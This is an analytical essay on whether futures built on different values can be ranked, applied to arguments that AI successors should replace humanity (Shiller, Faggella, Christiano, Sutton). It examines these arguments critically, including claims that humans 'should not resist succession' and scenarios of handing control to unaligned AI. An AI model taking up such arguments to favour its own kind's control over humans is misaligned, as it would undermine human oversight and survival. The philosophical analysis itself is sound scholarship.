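# Can Futures Built on Different Values Be Ranked? Incomparability and the Case for AI Successors

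## What it means to say that two futures cannot be ranked

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machine minds with values unlike ours could make a better future than humanity would, and that people should be willing to hand the world over to them. One reply, from the theory of value, is that futures built on very different values cannot be ranked, so "better" and "worse" do not apply when comparing them. Philosophers developed the ideas behind this reply by studying smaller choices, such as those between careers or holidays, and most of this work dates from the 1980s onwards.

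In one possible future, human beings live on for a very long time. They raise children, make music, quarrel, make discoveries and grieve for their dead. In another, humanity dwindles peacefully over a few centuries, and artificial minds spend the following ages on pursuits that they value and that no human language has a word for. Each of these is a whole future, meaning the complete later history of the world under one course of events, evaluated as a single item. Is the machine future better than the human one, worse, or exactly as good? If none of those answers seems right, why is that?

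A worthy successor is an artificial mind or civilisation good enough, by some stated test, that humanity should willingly let it shape the future in our place. Daniel Faggella, the writer most closely linked with the phrase, has his own test. Successionism is the broader view that the replacement of humanity by artificial minds would be acceptable or good. "Good enough" could mean "at least as good as what humanity would have done". The test then compares whole futures, and a candidate can pass only if the two futures can be ranked. The phrase could also mean that the successor meets some fixed standard. A candidate could do that without any ranking of futures, though people might then ask why meeting the standard is a reason for humanity to step aside.

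### Complete and partial rankings

"Better than" is a relation between two items, like "heavier than". John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, takes it to be a matter of logic that the relation is asymmetric and transitive. Asymmetry means that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x. Transitivity means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. x is worse than y when y is better than x. Equal goodness requires more than neither item being better. On the definition Broome favours, x and y must also compare the same way with everything else, so that anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other.

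A ranking is complete if any two items stand in one of these three relations. Weight, for example, ranks physical objects completely. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Economists call one social arrangement Pareto-better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This relation is asymmetric and transitive, but it ranks neither arrangement above the other when switching between them benefits one person and harms another. Logic allows such gaps because asymmetry and transitivity are conditional principles. They restrict how items can be ranked but don't require every pair to be ranked.

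Comparing two things also requires a standard of comparison, which Ruth Chang (2013) calls a covering value or covering consideration. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, she argues that nothing is better than anything else "full stop", just as one stick is not greater than another unless we specify a respect such as length or mass. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but clearly differ in market price. Likewise, anyone could rank the two futures by how long they last or how many minds they contain. The dispute is about richer standards, especially welfare and overall goodness.

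### The small-improvement test

Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career of travel and adventure and a secure office career that pays $60,000 a year. She knows both lines of work well and has thought about the choice for months, but neither career seems better to her. We can test whether they are equally good by raising the office salary to $60,500. The raise makes the office career better than it was, so if the two careers had been equally good, the office career would now be better than the adventurous one. But neither seems better to her even after the raise, so the two careers were not equally good.

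Let A and B be two items and A+ a slightly improved A. If neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equal either, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them. Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) set the terms of the modern debate, used the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, R. Duncan Luce had already published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

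A small raise does not settle the graduate's choice between careers, but a large one might. Broome imagines a continuous series of secure careers that differ only in income. Those with enormous salaries are better than the adventurous career, and those with the lowest salaries are worse. For a range of salaries in between, no ranking seems to hold. The same could be true of futures. Even if one human future and one machine future cannot be ranked, other such pairs might be, and the ranking may be easy when one of the futures is extremely good or bad.

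A numerical example shows how such a zone can arise. Suppose the adventurous career scores 9 for adventure and 3 for income, and the office career scores 4 and 8. If adventure has weight w and income has weight 1 − w, the adventurous career totals 3 + 6w and the office career 8 − 4w, so they tie at w = 0.5. A weighting is admissible if reasonable evaluation does not rule it out. Suppose that every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. The office career wins by 6.4 to 5.4 at 0.4 and loses by 5.6 to 6.6 at 0.6. Raising its income score from 8 to 8.2 does not settle the ranking, because it still loses at 0.6, by 5.68 to 6.6. The office career wins on every admissible weighting only when its income score is above 10.5, and loses on every one only when that score is below about 6.3. Each weighting gives a complete ranking, but if "better" means winning on all admissible weightings, the ranking is partial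 and leaves these two careers unranked.

The numbers are only illustrative, since there is no scale for measuring adventure. Broome finds the same structure in the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who allowed a range of weights for different people's good and kept only the rankings on which all the weights agree. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether, for a pair inside the zone, the claim that the office career is better is false or merely unsettled. Raz and Broome disagree about this.

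### Four claims that look alike

Someone who says that the two futures can't be ranked might mean any of four things, each with different consequences for the case for AI successors.

One future may in fact be better although we cannot tell which, perhaps because we know too little about machine minds or have not thought hard enough about value. The philosopher Donald Regan explains all apparent failures of ranking this way: one of the three ordinary relations always holds, but it is sometimes hard to see which. The way people run the small-improvement test gives his view some support. A person who did not know which of two closed boxes held more coins would also not know after someone added one coin to the left-hand box. She would still hesitate, even though one box held more coins or the two held the same number. To answer this objection, a defender of the test must claim that it is false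 that either career is better, not just that the graduate cannot identify a better one.

A much stronger claim is that the futures are incomparable, meaning that the standard applies to both, but neither is better and they are not equal. Raz calls such options incommensurable, defining this as the case where neither "is better than the other nor are they of equal value", in a passage reprinted in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). His test for it is the small-improvement test. Cristian Constantinescu's *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011) spells out how strong this definition is, since it requires that "x is better", "x is worse" and "they are equal" all be false. Even an observer who knew everything about both futures would therefore be unable to rank them.

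Chang instead calls two items incomparable with respect to a value V if "there is no positive value relation that holds between them with respect to V". A positive relation describes how two items relate, as "X is better than Y" does, whereas "X is not better than Y" only rules out one possibility. Her definition and Raz's would pick out the same cases if the three familiar relations were the only positive ones, but Chang thinks there is a fourth.

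Chang calls this fourth relation being on a par. Items on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*, supports the idea with the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their arts are so different that "equally creative" seems wrong too. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to a hack, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. Chang then relies on the principle that, between items of very different kinds, a small change in one dimension cannot turn comparability into incomparability. Applying this principle at each step from the hack back to Michelangelo shows that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since neither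 of the two is more creative and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

The argument depends entirely on this principle, which several philosophers have rejected. Long chains of seemingly harmless steps also create paradoxes with vague words like "heap" and "bald", and Chang accepts that she has to show separately that neither the chaining argument nor the small-improvement argument depends on vagueness. She also agrees that the small-improvement argument alone does not establish incomparability. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as her case against each rival explanation. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity without the chain. On his account, x is better than y if reason requires us to prefer x, and the two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer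 either. If the two futures were on a par, one informed person could prefer the human future and another the machine future without either making a mistake. Chang adds that someone who faces such a choice may settle it by a commitment of her own.

The remaining possibility is that no common standard applies. Chang calls this noncomparability, and her example is comparing the number four and dreams for tastiness. Since neither has a taste, it would be odd to call them incomparable in taste. Incomparability needs a standard that covers both items but fails to order them. The Stanford entry sets noncomparability aside because it is of no interest for practical reasoning. That seems fair for numbers and dreams, since no one will ever have to choose between them by taste. Whole futures may be different, because someone could really have to choose between a future full of human happiness and one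 full of activity to which the concept of happiness does not apply. If her standard were happiness, it would not cover the second future, and she would need another standard or a reason to think that there is none.

### No common unit

The word "incommensurable" causes further confusion because Raz uses it as a synonym for "incomparable", while Chang calls two values incommensurable only if no scale with units, such as inches or degrees, measures both. If fairness and pleasure were incommensurable in her sense, nobody could call fairness three times as valuable as pleasure, or twenty units more valuable.

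Even if the values of two futures share no common unit, it may still be possible to rank them. The idea of incommensurability began with the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is still longer. People also rank things without units in ordinary life. For example, a person can put her obligations in order of importance without knowing how much more important each is than the next. Derek Parfit suggested an intermediate case, in which the difference has a size but an imprecise one, as when a critic judges a poet a good deal better than a historian but can give only a rough range for the difference.

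Two futures that share no common unit of value may still be comparable, though it is easy to assume otherwise. Allan McCay, who has written about incommensurability and AI since 2018, describes it as arising when considerations differ so much in kind that people cannot meaningfully compare them "by a single metric". This could mean that the considerations share no unit, or that they cannot be compared at all. The difference matters a good deal to the case for AI successors. Very likely, no single unit measures both a human friendship and some good that only machines can enjoy. If a critic shows this, it follows that nobody can calculate how far one future exceeds the other, but a successionist can accept that and still hold that the machine future is better.

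### Broome's alternative: vagueness

Broome denies that one option is ever really incomparable in value with another. He thinks the graduate's two careers are a borderline case of "better than", just as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald", so it is neither true nor false that the office career is better.

Broome distinguishes hard from soft indeterminacy. In hard indeterminacy, which is Raz's incomparability, it is false that either item is better and false that they are equally good. In soft indeterminacy, these statements are neither true nor false. Broome explains soft indeterminacy with supervaluation, a standard theory of vague language. On this theory, a vague word has a number of acceptable sharpenings, or ways to make it precise, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. The admissible weightings in the career example can serve as sharpenings of "better".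 The office career wins on some of them, the adventurous one wins on others, and they tie at one point. No single verdict holds on every sharpening, but "one of the two is better, or they are equally good" does, so it is true. A follower of Broome could likewise say that one of the two futures is better or they are equally good, but that it is indeterminate which of these relations holds.

Broome's original argument rests on the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Broome defends it with an example in which each new suburb of Canberra is named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose that two candidates remain, Wye and Exe, and that it is false that Wye is the greater but not false that Exe is. Exe should clearly get the suburb, and this could hardly be so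 clear unless Exe were the greater. Now suppose that the series of office careers had a zone of real incomparability in the middle, with a blurred upper edge. For a salary in the blur, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, and not false that the office career is better. By the principle, the office career would then be better, so the edge would not be blurred after all. A zone of incomparability must therefore have sharp edges, and at the upper one a single extra dollar would turn "the office career is better" from false to true. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that there is no such zone.

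Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. When he plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and beyond that he does not care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. A parallel comparison with China implies that France is definitely not large. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts that this refutes the principle in general, though he calls the example contrived and thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

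He keeps his conclusion for other reasons. One is that the case for the office career seems to grow stronger as its salary rises through the zone. Vagueness explains this, because the claim that the office career is better comes out true on more and more sharpenings, whereas real incomparability would stay the same throughout the zone. Another reason comes from the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain in order to stay, then changes his mind the next day and takes a more dangerous one. He has ended up with something worse than he could have had. If the options were truly incomparable, each of his choices was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If they were vaguely ranked, every sharpening makes one choice or the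 other a mistake. *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view, but without the collapsing principle, which Elson, its author, helped to refute.

Chang's main objection, in the same collection, is that a decree can settle a vague case but not a hard choice. Stipulating that "bald" covers the man with thinning hair settles the matter, but if the graduate stipulates that "better" favours the office career, she still does not know how the two careers compare. Chang calls this open question a "resolutional remainder". The objection seems right for whole futures, since a committee that defined "better" to favour machines would not have given anyone a reason to welcome them. A defender of vagueness could answer that the decree about "better" leaves people dissatisfied because much more depends on that word than on "bald".

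### Why the difference matters

All of these conditions feel much the same to a person who compares the two futures and reaches no verdict, but what she should do next depends on which one she is in. If the ranking exists but is unknown, she has reason to study whether the machines would feel anything, what their pursuits amount to, and which theory of value is correct. If the futures are incomparable, she could learn all of that and still have no ranking. Andersson and Herlitz make this point about a smaller case, saying that no expert and no amount of study will reveal whether music is a higher art than sculpture. If "better" is vague, there is nothing left to discover about which future is better once the facts are known, although people might still choose to make the word more precise. If the futures are on a par, the comparison is complete and parity is its result.

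It is harder to tell whether two futures are incomparable than whether two careers are. The graduate knows both careers well, so it is at least plausible that her hesitation does not come from missing information. Nobody knows that much about a civilisation of minds that do not yet exist. A failure to rank the two futures today is therefore weak evidence that they are incomparable, because ignorance alone would produce it. Even someone convinced that many human and machine futures are incomparable has reason to keep inquiring for now, since the facts about a particular machine future determine whether it is incomparable with a human one or clearly better or worse.

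## The case that AI successors could be better than a human future

A machine future would be easiest to rank above a human one if its inhabitants wanted the same things people want and got more of them. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) builds its case on successors of this kind and concludes that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Other writers, who welcome successors with different values from ours, have a harder task because they can't simply point to more of what people already count as good.

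### Better lives by design

One of Shiller's two assumptions is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in whatever morally relevant ways they wish. He has in mind consciousness, emotion, happiness and unhappiness, personal relationships, creativity, free will in whatever sense humans have it, and philosophical, religious or artistic insight. With the right design, an artificial creature could fall in love or write a novel about self-doubt.

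Consciousness is the most controversial item, and Shiller argues for it only briefly, in a footnote. Interactions among neurons seem to start and control everything people do, so if artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers should be able to build a creature that acts as we do. Such a creature might still feel nothing, but people already credit other animals with experiences because the animals behave as we do and similar cognitive processes produce the behaviour. Shiller thinks we would be under considerable pressure to credit machines with experiences for the same reasons. The argument is strongest for machines that work much as brains do, and weaker for those that produce the same behaviour in a quite different way.

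He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out the traits that make human lives go badly. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. People therefore age, lose their mobility and sharpness, fall ill and die. They give in to harmful temptations, want to be kinds of people they cannot be, and treat one another with cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. Shiller denies that intelligence requires any of this, and thinks artificial creatures could be rational, caring, loyal, good-humoured, emotionally stable and permanently healthy.

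### From not harming future people to benefiting them

Even if artificial creatures would live better than humans, it does not follow that anyone should create them in place of humans, so Shiller adds the Future Beneficence Principle. According to this principle, we should make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make later generations much better off, even if doing so changes who those later beings are.

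Under Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers that of future generations by comparatively far more, even if our choice affects who they are. The final clause deals with the non-identity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so over time it changes which people exist. Suppose a country burns its fuel now, and the people who live there in two centuries are worse off than the population would have been if the country had conserved it. Those particular people would never have existed if the country had conserved its fuel, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that burning it harmed any of them. Most people still think burning it would be wrong, and Shiller's principle captures that judgement.

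Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts the principle about harm should accept the principle about benefit, because it is hard to justify treating them differently. He finds suspect the distinction between harming as doing something and failing to benefit as only allowing it. He argues that its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it. Neither of his principles depends on anyone's intentions.

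Someone might say instead that harming lowers people's well-being, while withholding a benefit only fails to raise it. But if each option brings different people into existence, no option lowers anyone's well-being from the level that person would otherwise have had. A rule against lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, which already favours the better future. A critic could answer that history has a default course, and that we must not push the future below it but need not push it above. Shiller thinks this makes sense only if we can tell where history is heading apart from our own choices, and he doubts that we can when the choice is whether to replace humanity.

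Shiller also considers what would follow if only harms counted. Most policies with large effects on the far future will probably do both good and harm. If people had special reasons not to harm future generations but no reason to benefit them, they might have to reject policies that did far more good than harm. To avoid this, they have to give benefits some weight. That seems right, but it doesn't fully support the Future Beneficence Principle, because someone could let a policy's benefits offset its harms and still deny that we should make sacrifices to turn a good future into an even better one. Shiller's case therefore depends mostly on the point about choosing between levels of well-being.

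### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that well-designed artificial creatures could come much closer. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, so whatever sustains a human population is not available for an artificial one. He concludes that once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

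Shiller's argument resembles a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001, under which parents who can choose among possible children should select the one with the best expected life. He applies the same thought to a choice between biological and artificial children. Shiller doesn't rest his case on Savulescu's principle, because he cares about all later generations as well as the next one. If the artificial successors could create a lasting utopia, the gains would keep accumulating, and the reason to choose artificial children would be stronger.

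Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end through generational replacement, or by dwindling, with each generation significantly smaller than the one before. If every couple had one child, births would halve each generation. A population of eight billion would fall to about eight million in ten generations, or roughly three centuries, without shortening anyone's life. The process would also have to be comfortable, because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the burden on ourselves is comparatively light. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans must be lonely or despairing, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company.

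Shiller claims that replacing ourselves is the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, but he neither affirms nor denies that we have a moral obligation to do it. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have human children if they choose. Humanity would survive if even a small group used that right generation after generation, so his thesis is best understood as a claim about what people should choose together. He also finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, given how much wild animals suffer.

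### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

One objection is that good lives may need flaws. An achievement is worth more when the person might have failed, and someone who always got whatever she wanted might be happy but find her life meaningless. Shiller agrees, but he answers that this favors a human future only if human lives already contain something close to the ideal mix of obstacles, or if designers could not build the useful flaws into artificial creatures. It would be extraordinary luck if evolution had given us just the right amount of misery. People don't consider themselves fortunate to be prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that being solvent will mean more to them later.

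Designers could also add limits. They could make creatures that die, gamble, or look for romantic love and mostly fail to find it because of their own insecurities. Shiller concedes that overcoming a self-imposed limit may be worth less than overcoming an external one. This seems a bigger problem for humans who redesign themselves than for artificial creatures, whose limits would come from their designers.

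Medicine and genetics might instead rid human beings of their defects, so that nobody would need to replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh. Human bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, and genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that fixing one problem may create a larger one. This forecast could be wrong, but his other reply doesn't depend on it. However healthy and kind people became, they would still have large bodies that need food and space, and feeding them has already turned much of the Earth's surface over to farming. Artificial creatures might need far less. But if humans could live as well as artificial creatures, the case for replacement would rest entirely on this difference in food and space. Its strength would then depend partly on whether more good lives make a world better, which philosophers dispute.

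Another objection is that humanity adds to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller accepts that filling the Earth with identical creatures would lose something, however good their lives. But he argues that humans share one physical and psychological profile, and that the same resources could support a much more varied population of artificial creatures. He answers those who value natural diversity in particular that humanity has destroyed much of it, and that a successor population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to its natural state. This reply is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that we replace wild animals too. Shiller also says it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied.

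Shiller would also let a token number of people live on in small communities, if the survival of the species matters for its own sake. This softens the proposal a good deal, because nearly everything Shiller hopes to gain from extinction could then happen without extinction.

Shiller recognises that some readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, and he considers three objections they might raise. First, they might say that nobody can create artificial minds, or that nobody could know whether they had succeeded. Shiller finds the doubt about knowing very reasonable, but it does not affect the moral question, and a better understanding of minds could remove it. Second, they might say that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. Third, they might say that humans have a value that successors could not easily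 replace. Naturalness is the obvious candidate, since artificial creatures lack it by definition, but Shiller thinks that treating it as a chief virtue is ad hoc.

The appeal to irreplaceable value looks the most promising of these for someone who accepts Shiller's forecasts about technology. Shiller looks for a valuable feature that humans have and successors would lack, and he is right that such features are hard to find. But a person might be attached to humanity itself rather than to any feature of it. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race.

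### Why these successors would rank higher

Neither of the graduate's two careers ranked above the other because each was better in some way. Comparing humans with Shiller's successors involves no such trade-off. Suppose a typical human life scores 6 for friendship, 5 for achievement and 4 for enjoyment, while a successor's life scores 8, 8 and 9. The successor's life is then better however we weight the three goods, so we don't have to decide how much achievement a given amount of friendship is worth.

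The efficiency claim strengthens this result. Suppose the same resources can support either ten humans with a well-being of 60 each or fifty artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. The artificial population has the higher total, 4,500 against 600, and the higher average. Those who want to maximise total well-being and those who want to maximise average well-being would both choose it.

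If Shiller's assumptions hold, the successors live better by a scale that people already use to compare human lives, although some philosophers doubt that such a scale can extend to very different kinds of mind. The argument works because he stipulates that designers can give successors as much as they like of everything that makes a human life good. It doesn't help us evaluate a machine civilisation that has no use for friendship and pursues other things.

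### Faggella and the flame of consciousness

At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, Faggella said that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). People could ask questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", he said, or they could ask the cosmic questions. He suggests that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he means the capacity to have experiences and to give rise to moral value. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. If AI could spread consciousness much further, and produce bliss and kinds of moral value that humans could never dream of, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

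On this view, a worthy successor must be conscious as well as capable, because a brilliant machine that felt nothing would not keep consciousness going. It must also take consciousness further than humans could. In *AI After Us*, the writer Robert Wright (2026) discussed with Faggella whether an AI's sentience matters, which traits a worthy successor needs and which succession scenarios to avoid. Faggella therefore does not welcome every way machines might take over.

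He also hosts *The Trajectory*, an interview series on which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future, and his guests have quite different tests in mind. According to the title of Faggella's *Robin Hanson*, an interview with the economist, a successor must be adaptive. In Faggella's *Joscha Bach*, the cognitive scientist talks about building an artificial general intelligence "to play the longest games". Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith* presents a wiser civilisation with AI at its disposal as the successor. These tests may favour different candidates, since the most adaptive successor might not be wise and a wise civilisation might turn down a chance to spread.

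An appeal to new kinds of value makes the ranking harder. Suppose the human future scores 8 for familiar goods and 0 for some good that only machines can enjoy, while the machine future scores 2 and 10. If the new good has weight u and the familiar goods have weight 1 − u, the human future totals 8 − 8u and the machine future 2 + 8u, so the machine future is ahead only if u is above 0.375. People can narrow the range of admissible weightings between adventure and income because they know what both are like. The harder a good is for humans to imagine, the less basis they have for narrowing the range. A range for u from 0.1 to 0.9 would leave these two futures unranked, because it includes values on both sides of 0.375.

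Faggella could avoid the problem by counting only how much consciousness a future contains. But misery is conscious too, so he would also have to separate good experience from bad. People do know a little about bliss. If the successors' advantage were mainly bliss, the argument would be close to Shiller's, extended over more space and time.

### Christiano's good successor

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He uses "aligned" narrowly, to describe an AI that tries to do what the people it works for want. People who give such an AI power don't really give up control, so he asks which unaligned AIs people could reasonably hand the universe to. Later posts such as *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* and *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* take up his question.

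Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If the future with an aligned AI has value 1 and extinction has value 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He applies the test mainly to what the successor would do with the other stars and galaxies, and sets aside what would happen to people on Earth.

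The gamble can measure the value of a machine future without a unit that human and machine goods share. But the person taking the test must have a preference. Someone who finds the two futures incomparable may be unable to choose between the successor and the gamble, even if the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 11%. This is the small-improvement test again, with a change in probability instead of a raise in salary.

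Christiano separates two questions that AI enthusiasts tend to confuse, whether an AI's own experiences matter morally and whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. Someone could show that machines deserve kindness without giving any reason to welcome what they would do with the universe. Optimists often think of AI systems as our children, who will spread through space and make their own strange art. Christiano finds it just as reasonable to compare them to a corporation, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that fills the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also expects engineers to be able to build systems optimised to win sympathy, which would make anyone who raised doubts about them look like a monster.

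He nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He finds the golden rule compelling, and he would hesitate to harm aliens for the same reasons he would hesitate to harm people in another country. If alignment proves very difficult, humanity might have to choose between a serious risk of extinction and handing control to minds that are alien but decent, and a good citizen of the cosmos might then choose to hand over control.

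Christiano sharpens the point with a strategy that he calls implausible. Engineers simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take charge of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from the civilisation that had simulated it. He thinks this swap would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. To keep selfish civilisations from profiting, the engineers would hand over control only to aliens who would have done the same in their place. If one civilisation in ten passed this test, the engineers would need about ten attempts. Christiano adds that we cannot rule out that we are in such a simulation ourselves, being tested for our generosity.

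He admits that this is strange. The swap would also show only that a civilisation with origins much like ours could be a good successor, and most of the machines anyone is likely to build would not have such origins. He still strongly prefers an aligned AI, because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible, and he treats a good unaligned successor as a plan B. When he wrote the essay, he guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He said that more thought could change the figure to 0% or to more than 90%.

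*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* proposes a more hopeful explanation for the low estimates that many people give, which is that they may be picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The paper cites a Twitter poll in support, but such a poll is weak evidence of why people hold their views. Even if the stereotype is misleading, an AI whose goals are neither random nor absurd could still want things that are not worth having, as the PepsiCo example suggests.

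One reader of Christiano's essay objected that if we would gladly give the universe to an AI, its values must match ours at some level, so it isn't unaligned. This seems right if "unaligned" means having values we consider bad, but Christiano defines the term only by whether the AI is trying to do what people want. The objection does show that his standard is a human one, since he asks whether we, after enough reflection, would be happy with what the successor did.

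### Sutton on the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". His argument has four steps: humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run, and no body that could impose one; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

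Even if each step is correct, the argument does not show that any future is better than another. A takeover by machines could be both inevitable and terrible, and Sutton accepts that succession might turn out well or badly. He has separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed entities. Designed minds would understand themselves well enough to design others, unlike living things, which replicate without understanding how they work. He thinks people should be proud to bring about this change. In Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage and a sense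 of adventure.

However, a later stage isn't necessarily better. Stars came after dust, but that order alone would not have given anyone a duty to help them form sooner. Sutton would have to explain what makes a world of designed minds better than a world of replicating ones. He mentions understanding, and he thinks humanity's record so far is pretty bad, but neither point is a comparison of whole futures.

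Sutton has been blunt about what might be lost. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he has said that AI might push humans out of existence, and that people "should not resist succession". Speaking in 2015, he asked whether it would be so bad if humans turned out not to be the last form that intelligent life takes. The writer David A. Price later asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. According to extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He was more careful with Patel, saying that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which would rule out a successor that wiped them out.

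Sutton also argues that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He may be right, but Christiano's distinction applies here, because a duty not to enslave a mind does not imply a duty to let it decide what happens to everyone else.

Patel pressed Sutton on the comparison with children. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, kinship would not make us comfortable about handing over power. Patel wanted AI systems to learn good values, as children do. Sutton asked in return whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He also said that it feels to him like a choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or recoil from them. If he is right, his position fits best with Chang's idea of parity, which leaves people free to commit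 themselves to either future. But their commitment would not make the machine future better, and someone who committed herself to humanity would not be making a mistake.

### Who holds these views

The idea that machines are humanity's offspring is older than the current AI boom. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and looked forward to a world that belonged to "the children of our minds". In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Effective accelerationism, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, aims to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

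Faggella has brought together people with such views. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) puts attendance at about 100 for his "Worthy Successor" symposium in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The September 2025 meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences was invitation-only. Vox's reporter met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

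The guests wanted different futures. Some were transhumanists, who hope to keep a version of humanity going with longer lives and enhanced minds. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and expected that only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems because they learn from human text.

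Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The evidence shows that people with this outlook work at important companies, but not how many. Carson attended the symposium without agreeing with its theme, so attendance does not imply agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI once boasted to Verdon in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he was talking about speed and did not endorse human extinction.

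Some people who work on AI safety may be successionists. *Why I am not a successionist* gives its author's impression that a large fraction of that community would accept the replacement of humanity by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI, and objects to that view. Such a successor would share human values, so the view fits Shiller's proposal better than Sutton's. Qureshi reports a related worry from the writer Jasmine Sun, who finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance while prominent people disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

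### What each argument needs in order to say "better"

Shiller's argument depends on a welfare scale that covers both humans and artificial creatures, and on successors who do at least as well as humans on everything the scale measures. If both conditions hold, the machine future is better without any trade-off. The more the successors' lives differ from ours, the less certain it is that they do as well on every human good. If they do worse on some, different weightings of those goods can again rank the two futures differently.

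Faggella needs a list of cosmic goods, which might include consciousness, bliss and forms of value that nobody has yet imagined. Sutton needs one too if he wants to say that the age of design is better and not just later. To rank two futures that each do better on different items, the list's defender also has to weight the items and explain why people who care about other things should accept those weights.

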